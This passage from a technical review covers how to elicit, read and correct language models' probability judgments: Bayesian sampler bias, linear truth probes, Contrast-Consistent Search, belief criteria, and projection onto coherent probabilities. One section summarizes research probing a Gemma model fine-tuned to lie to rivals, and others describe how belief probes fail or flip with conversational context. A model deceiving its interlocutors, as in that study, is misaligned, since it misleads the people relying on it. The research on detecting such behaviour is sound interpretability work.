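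Both accounts of human judgment predict how far each sum will be from zero on average. The average should be zero for a sum with as many added terms as subtracted ones, d for a sum with one extra added term, and 2d for a sum with two extra. The four models followed this pattern, and the larger model in each family had smaller deviations. When a model answered the same question five times, its answers varied most if their average was near one half, as they would if each answer came from a small sample.

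The pattern in the sums is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Zhu and Griffiths point out, anyone who answered 0.50 to every question would also produce it. They also acknowledge that their data don't distinguish between the two accounts. They prefer the Bayesian sampler because learning to predict the next word can resemble Bayesian inference, but they don't test this theoretical argument empirically. A language model that answers immediately has no obvious counterpart to the imagined cases, so N and b may only describe how strongly its answers lean towards 0.50.

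Newer models don't all have this bias. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen's token probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels added up to less than 1. In a study by Imannezhad and colleagues, GPT-5 gave probabilities for the four ways two states could go to Trump or Biden. Their sum differed from 1 by only 0.001 on average, whereas a sampler with N = 10 and b = 1 would overshoot by 0.17. However, GPT-5 had access to its last seven answers, so it may have adjusted the four probabilities to add up to 1.

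The people in that study missed by 1.25 on average. Answering 0.50 to all four questions would have missed by only 1, so a pull towards one half can't fully explain people's answers either. Imannezhad and colleagues note that a model based on quantum probability fitted the human answers better than the Bayesian sampler did.

### Undoing the bias

If the Bayesian sampler does describe a system, a tester can recover the underlying probabilities from its average answers. Solving the formula for p gives

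p = ((N + 2b) × average answer − b) / N.

With N = 10 and b = 1, this is (12 × average answer − 1) / 10. It turns 0.50, 0.333 and 0.25 back into 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, so the parts add up to the whole again. It also multiplies any scatter left in the averages by 1.2.

The tester doesn't need to know N and b separately, because p = (average answer − d) / (1 − 2d), where d = b / (N + 2b). In the example, d equals the excess, 0.083. But a tester who chooses d to remove an excess can make almost any three such answers fit, whether or not the sampler produced them. A fair test estimates d from some questions and checks it on others. Here, splitting the event into three parts should produce an excess of 0.167.

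Sundh and colleagues estimate the parameters from the scatter instead. They plot the variance of the repeated answers to each question against m(1 − m), where m is the average answer. If the sampler is right, the points lie around a straight line with slope 1/N and intercept −d(1 − d)/N, which together give N and d. This method doesn't use the logical relations between the events, so it is an independent check on a value of d estimated from the excess.

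The correction assumes that the underlying probabilities are coherent, that answers are pulled towards one half, and that N and b are the same for every question. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater allow a smaller N for events joined by "and" or "or", which take more effort to check. Suppose the system draws ten cases for the whole event but only five for each part. The average answers for the parts are then 0.357 and 0.286. Correcting them with N = 10 gives 0.329 and 0.243, which add up to 0.571, although the probability of the whole event is 0.50.

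The formula would convert an average answer of 0.05 to a probability of (0.6 − 1) / 10 = −0.04. Probabilities can't be negative, so a system that reliably gives such an answer can't be a sampler with N = 10 and b = 1.

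## Reading probabilities from a model's internal activations

The Bayesian sampler assumes that coherent probabilities lie behind a system's incoherent answers, and infers them from those answers. Anyone who has a model's weights can look more directly, by recording the model's internal activations while it processes a question and searching them for a probability that doesn't appear in its output.

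Zhu and colleagues, who used dice questions to show incoherence in Gemma-2-9b, give a reason to think a model may contain a coherent probability that gets distorted when the model expresses it in text. Language models can usually describe an event and its opposite correctly in words, even when the probabilities they state for the two don't add up to 1.

### Activations and probes

A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers. Each layer then adjusts the list, partly by adding information from earlier tokens. These numbers are the model's activations. In a large model, each list has thousands of entries, with no labels to show what they represent.

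Researchers commonly use a linear probe to read a quantity from a model's activations. The probe is a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. For example, two activations of 2 and −1 with weights 0.8 and 0.5 give a total of 1.1 and an output of e^1.1 / (1 + e^1.1) ≈ 0.75. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. If true statements lie further along it than false ones, researchers call it a "truth direction".

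*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical method. The researchers run statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" through the model and record one layer's activations at the last token. They fit the probe's weights on 70% of the statements so that its output is close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, then test it on the other 30%.

The probe's output looks like a probability, but training pushes it towards the truth, which may differ from the model's belief. Suppose a model gives a true statement a probability of 0.70. The label is 1, so the probe gets a better training score by outputting 0.99 than 0.70, if the activations allow it.

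A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies truth in its training statements. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes an early set of probes trained on statements without negations, such as "Penguins can fly". The probes classified over 80% of common facts correctly. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated statements.

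*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) provides better evidence that a model can hold a whole distribution in its activations. Researchers gave ordinary language models long sequences of symbols from hidden Markov models, which are small random machines that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols so far can use Bayes' theorem to work out how probable each state is. The researchers fitted linear probes to these probabilities at 1,000 positions in a sequence, and the probes read them well at the other 4,000.

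Across 40 machines, the probes recovered more about the hidden states than they could have from next-symbol predictions alone, which also depend on the hidden state. The size of the surplus matched the theoretical prediction for each machine. So a model can track a distribution that it never outputs. The researchers could show this because they knew the correct probabilities and could fit the probes to them, but nobody has a list of correct probabilities for a model's opinions about share prices or drug trials.

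### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to find a truth direction without any labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has five steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
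2. Run both through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Normalise the activations. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No".
4. Fit a linear probe that gives the first text a number p and the second a number p′, choosing the weights that make the average of (p + p′ − 1)² + min(p, p′)² as small as possible.
5. Answer a new question "yes" if the average of p and 1 − p′ is above 0.5.

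The quantity in step 4 is the loss. Some examples show what its two terms do:

| p | p′ | (p + p′ − 1)² | min(p, p′)² | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first term rewards consistency. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text would satisfy it, so the second term requires one of the two numbers to be near 0. The first term also penalizes a probe that outputs 0 for every text, which would satisfy the second term. The loss is zero only when the probe assigns 1 to one text and 0 to the other.

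This makes the method unsuitable for recovering degrees of belief. The pair 0.7 and 0.3 is coherent, but it has a loss of 0.09, which the probe can reduce by outputting values closer to 1 and 0. At best, the method shows which answer a model favours.

Normalisation matters because the easiest difference for a probe to find is the last word. A probe that gave 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would have zero loss, even though its output would not depend on which answer was correct. Subtracting the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for the "No" texts, is meant to remove that difference.

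The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true". A probe that gives every false text 1 and every true text 0 has zero loss too. For their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so a score couldn't fall below 50%. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could be used to identify the "true" end without labels.

The experiments covered six models and ten sets of questions. The averages exclude one model because it had already trained on most of the questions. The method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When wrongly answered questions preceded the real one, the accuracy of one model's own answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model stayed above 80%. These wrong answers had little effect on most of the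 other models, so this is a single example of the method doing well where a model's own answers went wrong.

### Other features that pass the test

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the loss can't single out knowledge. A probe can track any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, by giving p = 1 and p′ = 0 when the feature is present, and p = 0 and p′ = 1 when it is absent. The two numbers always sum to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero, and a probe that tracks truth can do no better.

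Farquhar and colleagues also proved that a probe with imperfect loss can be turned into one for any other feature. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, and the other feature calls for the opposite answer. Subtracting each number from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8. Both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1, but the original loss falls from 0.05 to 0.02 because its second term is biased towards low numbers for no good reason. They corrected this bias, which gave the two pairs the same loss.

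The proofs show that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. They took film reviews, asked whether each was positive, and added the word "Banana" to half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

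In another version, each prompt included a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice. The probes learned to detect Alice's opinion, regardless of the review. This failure is more worrying than the one with the bananas, because real text is full of people's opinions, and a probe that detects one of them could be mistaken for a probe that detects the model's own.

"Banana" can flip between the two texts of a pair even though both contain it. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains this by interactions between features. Suppose that, along some direction, prompts with "Banana" have activations of 1.5 for the positive ending and −1.5 for the negative one, while prompts with "Shed" have 0.5 and −0.5. The averages are 1 for positive endings and −1 for negative ones. Subtracting them leaves 0.5 and −0.5 for "Banana", but −0.5 and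 0.5 for "Shed". The normalisation has created a feature that flips within each pair and depends only on the added word.

To fix this, Laurito and colleagues sort the prompts into clusters with similar activations and normalise each cluster separately. In the example, this would leave zeros for both words. The method raised the accuracy of Contrast-Consistent Search from 0.53 to 0.77 on reviews with distracting words. They also failed to reproduce one of the earlier results, in which Alice's opinion was only implied. But they say that their method doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from the knowledge it attributes to a character.

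Contrast-Consistent Search is now mostly of historical interest. Farquhar and colleagues note that a simpler method, which takes the direction along which the paired activations differ most, is about 97% as effective. Most of the method's effectiveness therefore seems to come from the pairing, and very little from the consistency loss. Recent probe studies have mostly gone back to labelled examples, and pay more attention to what else the labels might correlate with.

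### More events and more probes

A pair of opposites is the weakest test of coherence, so Hess and Levine propose replacing the first term of the loss with a general measure of incoherence, the distance from the probe's outputs to the closest coherent set. For an event and its negation, one choice of distance reproduces the original term, (p + p′ − 1)², exactly. Another choice, based on how surprising the outcomes would be, penalises the same gap more heavily near 0 and 1. Outputs of 0.95 and 0.10 then receive about 3.6 times the penalty of 0.50 and 0.55, although both pairs sum to 1.05.

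The general measure works for any set of related events. If the set includes "warm", "rainy", "warm and rainy" and "warm or rainy", the probe's four outputs have to satisfy the probability laws that link them. Hess and Levine would also train a separate probe on each of several layers and word each statement in several ways. Four events, three layers and five wordings would give 60 outputs, and one joint distribution would have to come close to all of them.

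The proposal uses several probes because a model's beliefs, when it has any, may come from a bundle of internal rules of thumb that sometimes conflict, and each probe might pick up one of these. Under the proposal, the model would count as having beliefs about the events if the probes' outputs were nearly coherent. These beliefs can be uncertain, as when every probe gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads.

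If a large incoherence remains after training, there may be no belief to find. Hess and Levine add that the probes may instead have missed the right rules of thumb, and the incoherence alone doesn't show which is the case. The amount that remains also depends on how the training balances coherence against decisiveness, since the probe still needs a second term to keep it from assigning 0.5 to everything. Hess and Levine offer several options for that term when there are many events, but no obvious choice.

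Using more events rules out many false candidates. For example, there is no reason to expect the number of letters in a sentence to obey the laws for "and" and "or". But as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, many features other than belief are coherent, including truth in some other possible world. In the weather example, a probe could assign probability 1 to "cold and dry" and set every other probability to match. Its outputs would be coherent even on a warm, wet day. Alice would also pass the coherence test if she were consistent.

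### An autoencoder for dice

Zhu and colleagues tried to build the law for opposites into their method. They used a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which the first compresses its input into a few numbers and the second rebuilds the input from them. They compressed the list of activations at the end of a question such as "What is the probability of rolling a 5 on a 6-sided die?" to ten numbers.

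Training alternated between two tasks. In one, the second network had to rebuild the activations for the original question. In the other, the researchers reversed the sign of the first of the ten numbers, left the rest unchanged, and required the network to produce the activations for the opposite question, about rolling anything but a 5. The first number therefore had to encode whatever changes when an event is replaced by its opposite, while the others could encode what stays the same, such as the number of rolls.

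Log-odds also change sign when an event is replaced by its opposite, so the researchers read the first number as log-odds. A value of 1.1 means a probability of 0.75, and −1.1 means 0.25. The training used neither the true probabilities nor the model's stated probabilities.

They tested the result on 480 new pairs of dice events. The table shows how far the two probabilities in a pair were from summing to 1, along with two measures of accuracy:

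| Source of the probabilities | Average miss | Correlation with truth | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by Gemma-2-9b | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Stated, then divided by their sum | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Linear probe trained on true probabilities | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

The autoencoder reduced the incoherence by almost three quarters, but dividing each pair of stated probabilities by its sum reduced it much further. If a model states 0.70 and 0.50, dividing both by 1.20 gives 0.58 and 0.42, without any access to the model's activations. A single pair in which the model stated 0 for both events, which division can't repair, would account for the 0.002 that remained. The autoencoder's probabilities were also no more accurate than the stated ones. The two sets had a correlation of 0.90, so the autoencoder had mostly recovered the stated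 probabilities in a more coherent form.

The tidiness came largely from the design. Any quantity that changes sign between opposite questions will pass this test, whether or not it has much to do with probability. The results from other layers show this. In the tenth layer, the average miss was only 0.014, the lowest of any layer the researchers examined, but the correlation with the true probabilities was −0.47. The negative sign is the problem that Burns and colleagues had met, since opposites alone don't determine which end is which. But even with the sign corrected, the most coherent layer was the least informative. (These figures come from the training questions.)

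Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result, with the miss falling from 0.24 to 0.07 and no gain in accuracy. The linear probe in the last row shows the risk of training on labelled data, since it was almost perfect on its training questions but useless on dice it hadn't seen.

Zhu and colleagues got better results by putting both events in one prompt and letting Gemma reason before answering. The incoherence was almost zero, and the squared error fell to 0.07. As with any shared prompt, this doesn't show that the model had coherent probabilities beforehand, but for someone who only wants good probability estimates about dice, this method works better than the autoencoder.

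### Four requirements for a belief

If coherence can't identify a belief, other requirements have to help. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four, all of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: what the probe reads should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: the readings should roughly obey the laws of probability, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.
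- *Uniformity*: the same probe should work on different subjects, such as cities, numbers and people.
- *Use*: the model should draw on the representation when it works out what to write.

Accuracy is a criterion because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. It isn't sufficient, because researchers can test it only on settled questions. On those, "true" coincides with "easy to verify online" and "accepted by scientists", but the three differ on exactly the questions for which one would want to consult a probe. Uniformity helps because a probe that carries over between known subjects gives researchers more reason to expect it to work on unknown ones. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as partly a practical requirement, since a model might track truth differently in each subject, and nobody could then read its beliefs on a new one.

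Information in a model's activations counts as a belief only if the model uses it. To test this, a researcher can change the activations and see whether the output changes. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. The researcher shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the truth direction. If the model then recommends the newspaper instead of the umbrella, it was probably using that representation.

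Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on the small model Gemma-2-2B in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* They traced which internal features raised a probe's score and which determined the next token, then removed one group at a time. For a probe that detects toxic language, removing the features that contributed only to the probe's score cut that score by more than half and never changed the next token. Such a probe can be reliable even if what it reads plays no part in choosing the next token.

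The separation was less clear for truthfulness. Removing the probe's own features cut the truth score from 42 to 30 and changed the next token in 25% of cases. Removing the features that served both purposes cut the score to 3 and changed the token in 67%. This suggests that Gemma uses some of the same features to represent truth and to choose its next token, which is consistent with the fourth requirement. In the even smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe's own features left the truth score almost unchanged, so the result may not hold for every model.

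In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (ACL 2026), Mendozza and Søgaard used linear probes to test all four requirements. Large models did well on accuracy, and shifting their activations along a probe's direction reliably changed their behavior. Probes trained on varied data found directions that held across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard take the results to support the view that language models can have beliefs, at least on some philosophical accounts of belief.

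The moderate score, though, is on the requirement that matters most to someone who wants a joint distribution, so probe readings, like stated probabilities, need checking for conflicts and probably correcting. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* recommends treating coherence as a matter of degree, measuring representations against the laws of probability and studying where they depart from them.

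### The truth or the coming answer

A model usually gives the answer it represents as true, so a probe trained on ordinary questions could be detecting either the truth or the answer the model is about to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) separates the two with a game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report honestly to an ally and lie about to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always equal, so a probe trained only on allies gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the answer. Rival prompts can show which one it detects, because there the two are always opposite.

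Jayabahu trained probes to read a bit, which the prompt stated, from the activations of a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to every rival. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen 1 above a randomly chosen 0, so guessing would give 0.5. The probe trained on allies scored 0.006 on rivals, so it got the order almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still readable. However, this second probe may have been reading a retained copy of the prompt, so these results don't show that the model believed anything.

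Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that, on ordinary questions, probes for correctness mainly read how probable each answer is according to the model. They define an answer's probability as the total probability of all texts that express it, so synonyms count together. Using accurate labels, they trained two kinds of probe to score correct answers above wrong ones. The first kind learned from questions where the model gave the correct answer more probability, and the second from questions where it gave the wrong answer more. Compared with a simple ranking by token probability, the first kind picked the correct answer more often on new questions and the second kind picked it less often.

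They also trained probes to score the more probable of two wrong answers higher. Although these probes were trained without any correct answers, they still selected correct answers on new questions and beat the simple ranking on two of the three test sets. A probe that tracks the probability the model assigns to an answer will appear to detect truth whenever the model tends to be right.

This is a bigger problem for lie detection than for recovering a belief state, because a probe for beliefs should follow the model even when the model is wrong. But the probability of an answer may differ from the probability of an event, as it did for the forecaster who always said "no" to rain. A probe that reads the coming answer would give a probability of rain close to 0 for that forecaster. It would also add little to the token probabilities, which a tester can get without a probe.

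The way researchers construct a direction can cause a similar confusion. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that a direction computed in the standard way mostly encodes whether a text is an answer at all. To get a direction that tracks correctness, the researchers had to build it from the contrast between correct and incorrect answers.

### Directions that shift with the conversation

Herrmann and Levinstein left open how stable a belief should be over time. The question became more pressing when Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a probe's readings can reverse within a few turns, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. For each yes-or-no question, they had the model process both answers and measured how much higher the probe scored the factual one.

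The researchers first trained a probe on questions asked with no earlier conversation. Then they told the model it was "opposite day" and it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. After two examples, the probe scored the false answers higher, as one would expect if it had been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give. They therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day instruction, much as Jayabahu trained on both allies and rivals, so that it had to rely on something that stayed the same in both.

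The improved probe still reversed in other conversations. The researchers replayed a published conversation about whether a chatbot is conscious. The readings for basic science questions hardly changed, but those for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" flipped, so that the probe scored "yes" as the factual answer. A script in which the chatbot talks about chakras and ends up calling itself a god caused a similar reversal. In a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the sides took turns. Gemma hadn't written these scripts, but having them in its context was enough to change the readings. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

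A belief state can properly change when new evidence arrives, but a script in which a chatbot claims to be a god is poor evidence that it is one. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be playing a role suggested by the conversation. If so, the direction now represents what is true for the character, much as the earlier probes tracked what Alice thought. The model's own assessment may instead have changed in response to the poor evidence, and the probe's output would be the same in either case.

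*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) suggests a more demanding check, testing whether the readings respond correctly to context. If the context includes "it rained all night", the reading for "the streets are wet" should rise. The researchers also shift a premise's activations along the truth direction and check whether the reading for a related conclusion changes as it should. A feature that only happens to correlate with truth would be unlikely to pass.

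Researchers therefore need to test a probe in the context where they plan to use it, with questions on the same subject. Testing only with Lampinen's basic science questions would have been misleading, because the probe still classified them correctly at the end of the conversation about consciousness, when its readings on questions about consciousness had reversed.

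## Correcting inconsistent answers

Stated probabilities and probe readings both tend to be internally inconsistent, which makes them unsuitable for some uses. Someone pricing several related risks, for example, needs probabilities that fit one joint distribution. The usual remedy is projection, which replaces the answers with the closest coherent set.

### The nearest coherent answers

The procedure has four steps:

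1. List the atoms that the events can tell apart.
2. Write the probability of each event as a sum of atom probabilities.
3. Choose a measure of distance, and a weight for each answer.
4. Find the atom probabilities, none of them negative and all summing to 1, that bring the events' probabilities closest to the stated answers.

Take the four answers that lost money to a Dutch book earlier: 0.60 for A, 0.50 for B, 0.40 for "A and B" and 0.90 for "A or B". Let w₁, w₂, w₃ and w₄ be the probabilities of "both", "only A", "only B" and "neither". With least squares and equal weights, step 4 means making this sum as small as possible:

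(w₁ + w₂ − 0.60)² + (w₁ + w₃ − 0.50)² + (w₁ − 0.40)² + (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 0.90)²

The first two answers must have the same sum as the last two, but the sums are 1.10 and 1.30. Least squares splits the gap of 0.20 equally among the four answers, because changing each by 0.05 gives a sum of squares of 0.01, while changing only one by 0.20 gives 0.04. The corrected answers are 0.65, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.85. Subtraction then gives the probabilities of the atoms: 0.35 for both A and B, 0.30 for only A, 0.20 for only B and 0.15 for neither.

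Giving less reliable answers lower weights lets them move further. If "A or B" has half the weight of the others, it moves twice as far as each of them, and the answers become 0.64, 0.54, 0.36 and 0.82. Longer lists need a computer search. Hess and Levine start by giving every atom the same probability, then adjust the probabilities step by step in whichever direction reduces the distance fastest.

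Correction sometimes gives an atom a probability of 0. In the first weather example, a system gave 0.70 for warm, 0.60 for rain and 0.20 for both, which implies −0.10 for "cold and dry". Least squares moves each answer by a thirtieth, to 0.667, 0.567 and 0.233, which raises "cold and dry" to 0. This zero comes from the correction rather than from the system, because the original answers implied a negative probability and the nearest coherent answers put it at its lower limit. The same would happen with any reasonable measure of distance, so a zero produced by correction is weak evidence that the system rules anything out.

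### A lower total error, whatever happens

The correction has a surprising property. Nobody needs to know which events will happen to be sure that it reduces the total squared error of the answers:

| Atom that occurs | Error of stated answers | Error of corrected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Only A | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Only B | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Neither | 1.58 | 1.57 |

The correction can still make a single answer worse. If both events happen, the error for "A and B" rises from 0.36 to 0.42, because the correction lowered a probability that was already too low. The combined drop in the errors for A and for B is larger than this increase.

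Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that this holds for many scoring rules besides squared error. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by announcing the probability they believe. Squared error is proper. For example, someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.60 expects a penalty of 0.24 for announcing 0.60 and 0.2425 for announcing 0.65. Absolute error isn't proper, because the same person expects a penalty of 0.48 for announcing 0.60 and only 0.40 for announcing 1.

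The theorem covers any finite list of events and any continuous proper scoring rule. It guarantees that for every incoherent set of answers, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome, and that no other set does at least as well as a coherent set in every outcome. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) credits de Finetti with the first proof for squared error, in 1974, and allows some events to count for more than others.

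The proof is geometric. The stated probabilities for "warm", "rain" and "both" are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. Each atom is also a point, because it makes every event true (1) or false (0). A warm, rainy day is (1, 1, 1), a warm, dry day is (1, 0, 0), a cold, rainy day is (0, 1, 0) and a cold, dry day is (0, 0, 0). A joint distribution gives a weighted average of these four points, so the coherent answers fill the tetrahedron with these corners. The stated answers (0.70, 0.60, 0.20) lie just outside one face.

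At the nearest point of the tetrahedron, the line back to the stated point and the line to any corner meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, since otherwise a small step towards the corner would lead to an even nearer point. By Pythagoras's theorem, the nearest point is therefore closer to that corner than the stated point is. The squared distance to a corner is the total squared error if that corner's atom occurs, so the correction reduces the error in all four cases. For other proper scoring rules, a matching measure called a Bregman divergence replaces squared distance, and the same argument works.

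The same reasoning applies to every point in the tetrahedron, including the true probabilities if there are any. In the dice experiment by Zhu and colleagues, dividing each answer in a pair by the pair's sum made the answers slightly less accurate. Correcting them by least squares instead couldn't have raised their squared error, as long as the error counts both events in each pair.

The correction guarantees a larger improvement when the answers were more incoherent. The total squared error falls by at least the squared distance that the answers moved, which was 0.01 in the example with A and B. If a model's 14 answers each need to move by 0.002 or less, the guaranteed reduction is less than 0.0001 in total. Projection is therefore an easy way to improve a very incoherent model, but it makes almost no difference to a nearly coherent one.

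### Choosing a distance

The choice of distance affects the result. Suppose a system gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 to the three results of a football match, which add up to 1.20. Three common corrections are:

| | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Least squares | 0.433 | 0.333 | 0.233 |
| Rescaling | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Binary Kullback–Leibler | 0.427 | 0.332 | 0.242 |

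Least squares subtracts the same amount from each answer, here 0.067. Rescaling divides each answer by the sum of the answers. Minimizing binary Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplies the odds of each result by the same factor, here about 0.74, so the odds of a home win fall from 1 to 0.74.

Least squares guarantees a better Brier score, which is how most people grade forecasts, and is easy to apply to any list of events. But it handles small probabilities badly. If the answers were 0.90, 0.28 and 0.02, subtracting 0.067 from each to make them sum to 1 would make the last one negative. The nearest coherent answers are 0.81, 0.19 and 0, which rule out an outcome that originally had a 2% chance.

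Rescaling would give 0.75, 0.23 and 0.02. It keeps the ratios between the answers, which makes sense if the system is better at judging the relative likelihood of two results than the probability of either alone. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2018) explains that rescaling also minimizes a distance from the original answers, a generalized form of Kullback–Leibler divergence. The main argument for using this distance is that it leads to the standard Bayesian rule for learning from evidence, while squared distance leads to rules with odd features.

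But rescaling can produce overconfident answers when the stated probabilities add up to less than 100%. Pettigrew imagines an epidemiologist who gives a 50% probability to a flu pandemic in a given year and 10% to no pandemic. Rescaling raises the probability of a pandemic to 83%, while least squares raises it to 70%. Rescaling also has no obvious divisor when the listed events overlap, as "draw" and "draw or away win" do.

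The binary version avoids both problems and gives the epidemiologist 75%. It treats an event and its opposite alike, and it matches the logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes a forecaster by the logarithm of 1/p when an event they gave probability p happens. Hess and Levine describe the distance as the extra surprise a forecaster should expect from using the stated answers if the corrected ones are right. In the football example with a 2% away win, the binary version gives 0.82, 0.17 and 0.01, so the small probability stays above zero. It also gives extreme answers a lot of influence, which is a drawback if they are mistaken.

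Kullback–Leibler divergence also depends on the direction of measurement. The accuracy theorem covers only the original direction, from the coherent answers to the stated ones. Hess and Levine prove that the reverse direction gives the most likely true probabilities if each answer is a frequency from independent observations of its event and is weighted by its number of observations. That may suit a panel of experts who have each counted something different.

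### Several models, prompts or repeats

A tester who asks three models the same questions, or asks one model in three wordings, has a panel of forecasters. Averaging their answers is the obvious approach, and it works if every forecaster is coherent and answers everything. It can fail if some of them refuse a question, even if nobody has contradicted themselves. This table adapts an example from Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*:

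| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.60 | – | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| B | 0.20 | – | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| A and B | – | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Each model's two answers are coherent, but the averages make "A and B" more likely than B. The last column uses Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi's coherent approximation principle, which finds the coherent probabilities with the smallest total squared distance from all the forecasters' answers. If the forecasters are coherent and all answer the same questions, the result is the plain average. When a question has several answers, it is enough to average them and then project the averages, weighting each by its number of answers.

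The exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of events grows, because the atoms multiply. Predd and colleagues had 1,598 events about company shares, built from 30 basic events that could produce more than a billion atoms. They therefore enforced only local constraints, grouping each compound event, such as "A and B", with its two parts, so that no group had more than three events. They corrected each group in turn and repeated the cycle until the answers settled, which took at most ten rounds. The whole set took about ten seconds on a computer from the early 2000s, whereas an earlier method had needed hours. No step can increase the total squared error, whichever events turn out to occur.

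Local coherence doesn't guarantee a joint distribution. Suppose A, B and C each have probability 0.50, and every pair has probability 0 of happening together. Any two of the events are coherent, since exactly one of them happens, but all three are not, because three mutually exclusive events would have a total probability of 1.50. In practice, checking coherence only locally seems to reduce accuracy very little. When Predd and colleagues corrected each person's forecasts of share prices separately, the average Brier score was 0.273, compared with 0.272 for the exact calculation.

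They tested the method on five panels of 17 to 47 people, each of whom judged 34 events:

| Brier score | Shares | Economy | Basketball 1 | Basketball 2 | Housing and pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.309 | 0.243 | 0.239 | 0.228 | 0.318 |
| Each person corrected | 0.273 | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.257 |
| Plain average | 0.286 | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.196 | 0.234 |
| Pooled and corrected | 0.245 | 0.200 | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.220 |

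Most of the improvement comes from averaging, which lowers the score by 0.042 across the five panels. Pooling with correction lowers it by another 0.016. The theorem guarantees that correction improves the score, but it doesn't guarantee any gain on a second measure, the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that didn't. Correcting each person separately raised this difference in all five panels; for shares, it rose from 0.064 to 0.109. So the correction did more than make the forecasts less extreme. Even so, the corrected share forecasts scored barely better than answering 0.50 to everything, which scores 0.25.

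Pettigrew asks whether one should correct each forecaster before averaging or average first and correct the result. Suppose a second epidemiologist gives 0.20 to the pandemic and 0.60 to there being none. With equal weights, the final probability of a pandemic is:

| Correction | Type of average | Correct first | Average first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Arithmetic | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rescaling | Arithmetic | 0.54 | 0.50 |
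| Least squares | Geometric | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Rescaling | Geometric | 0.56 | 0.56 |

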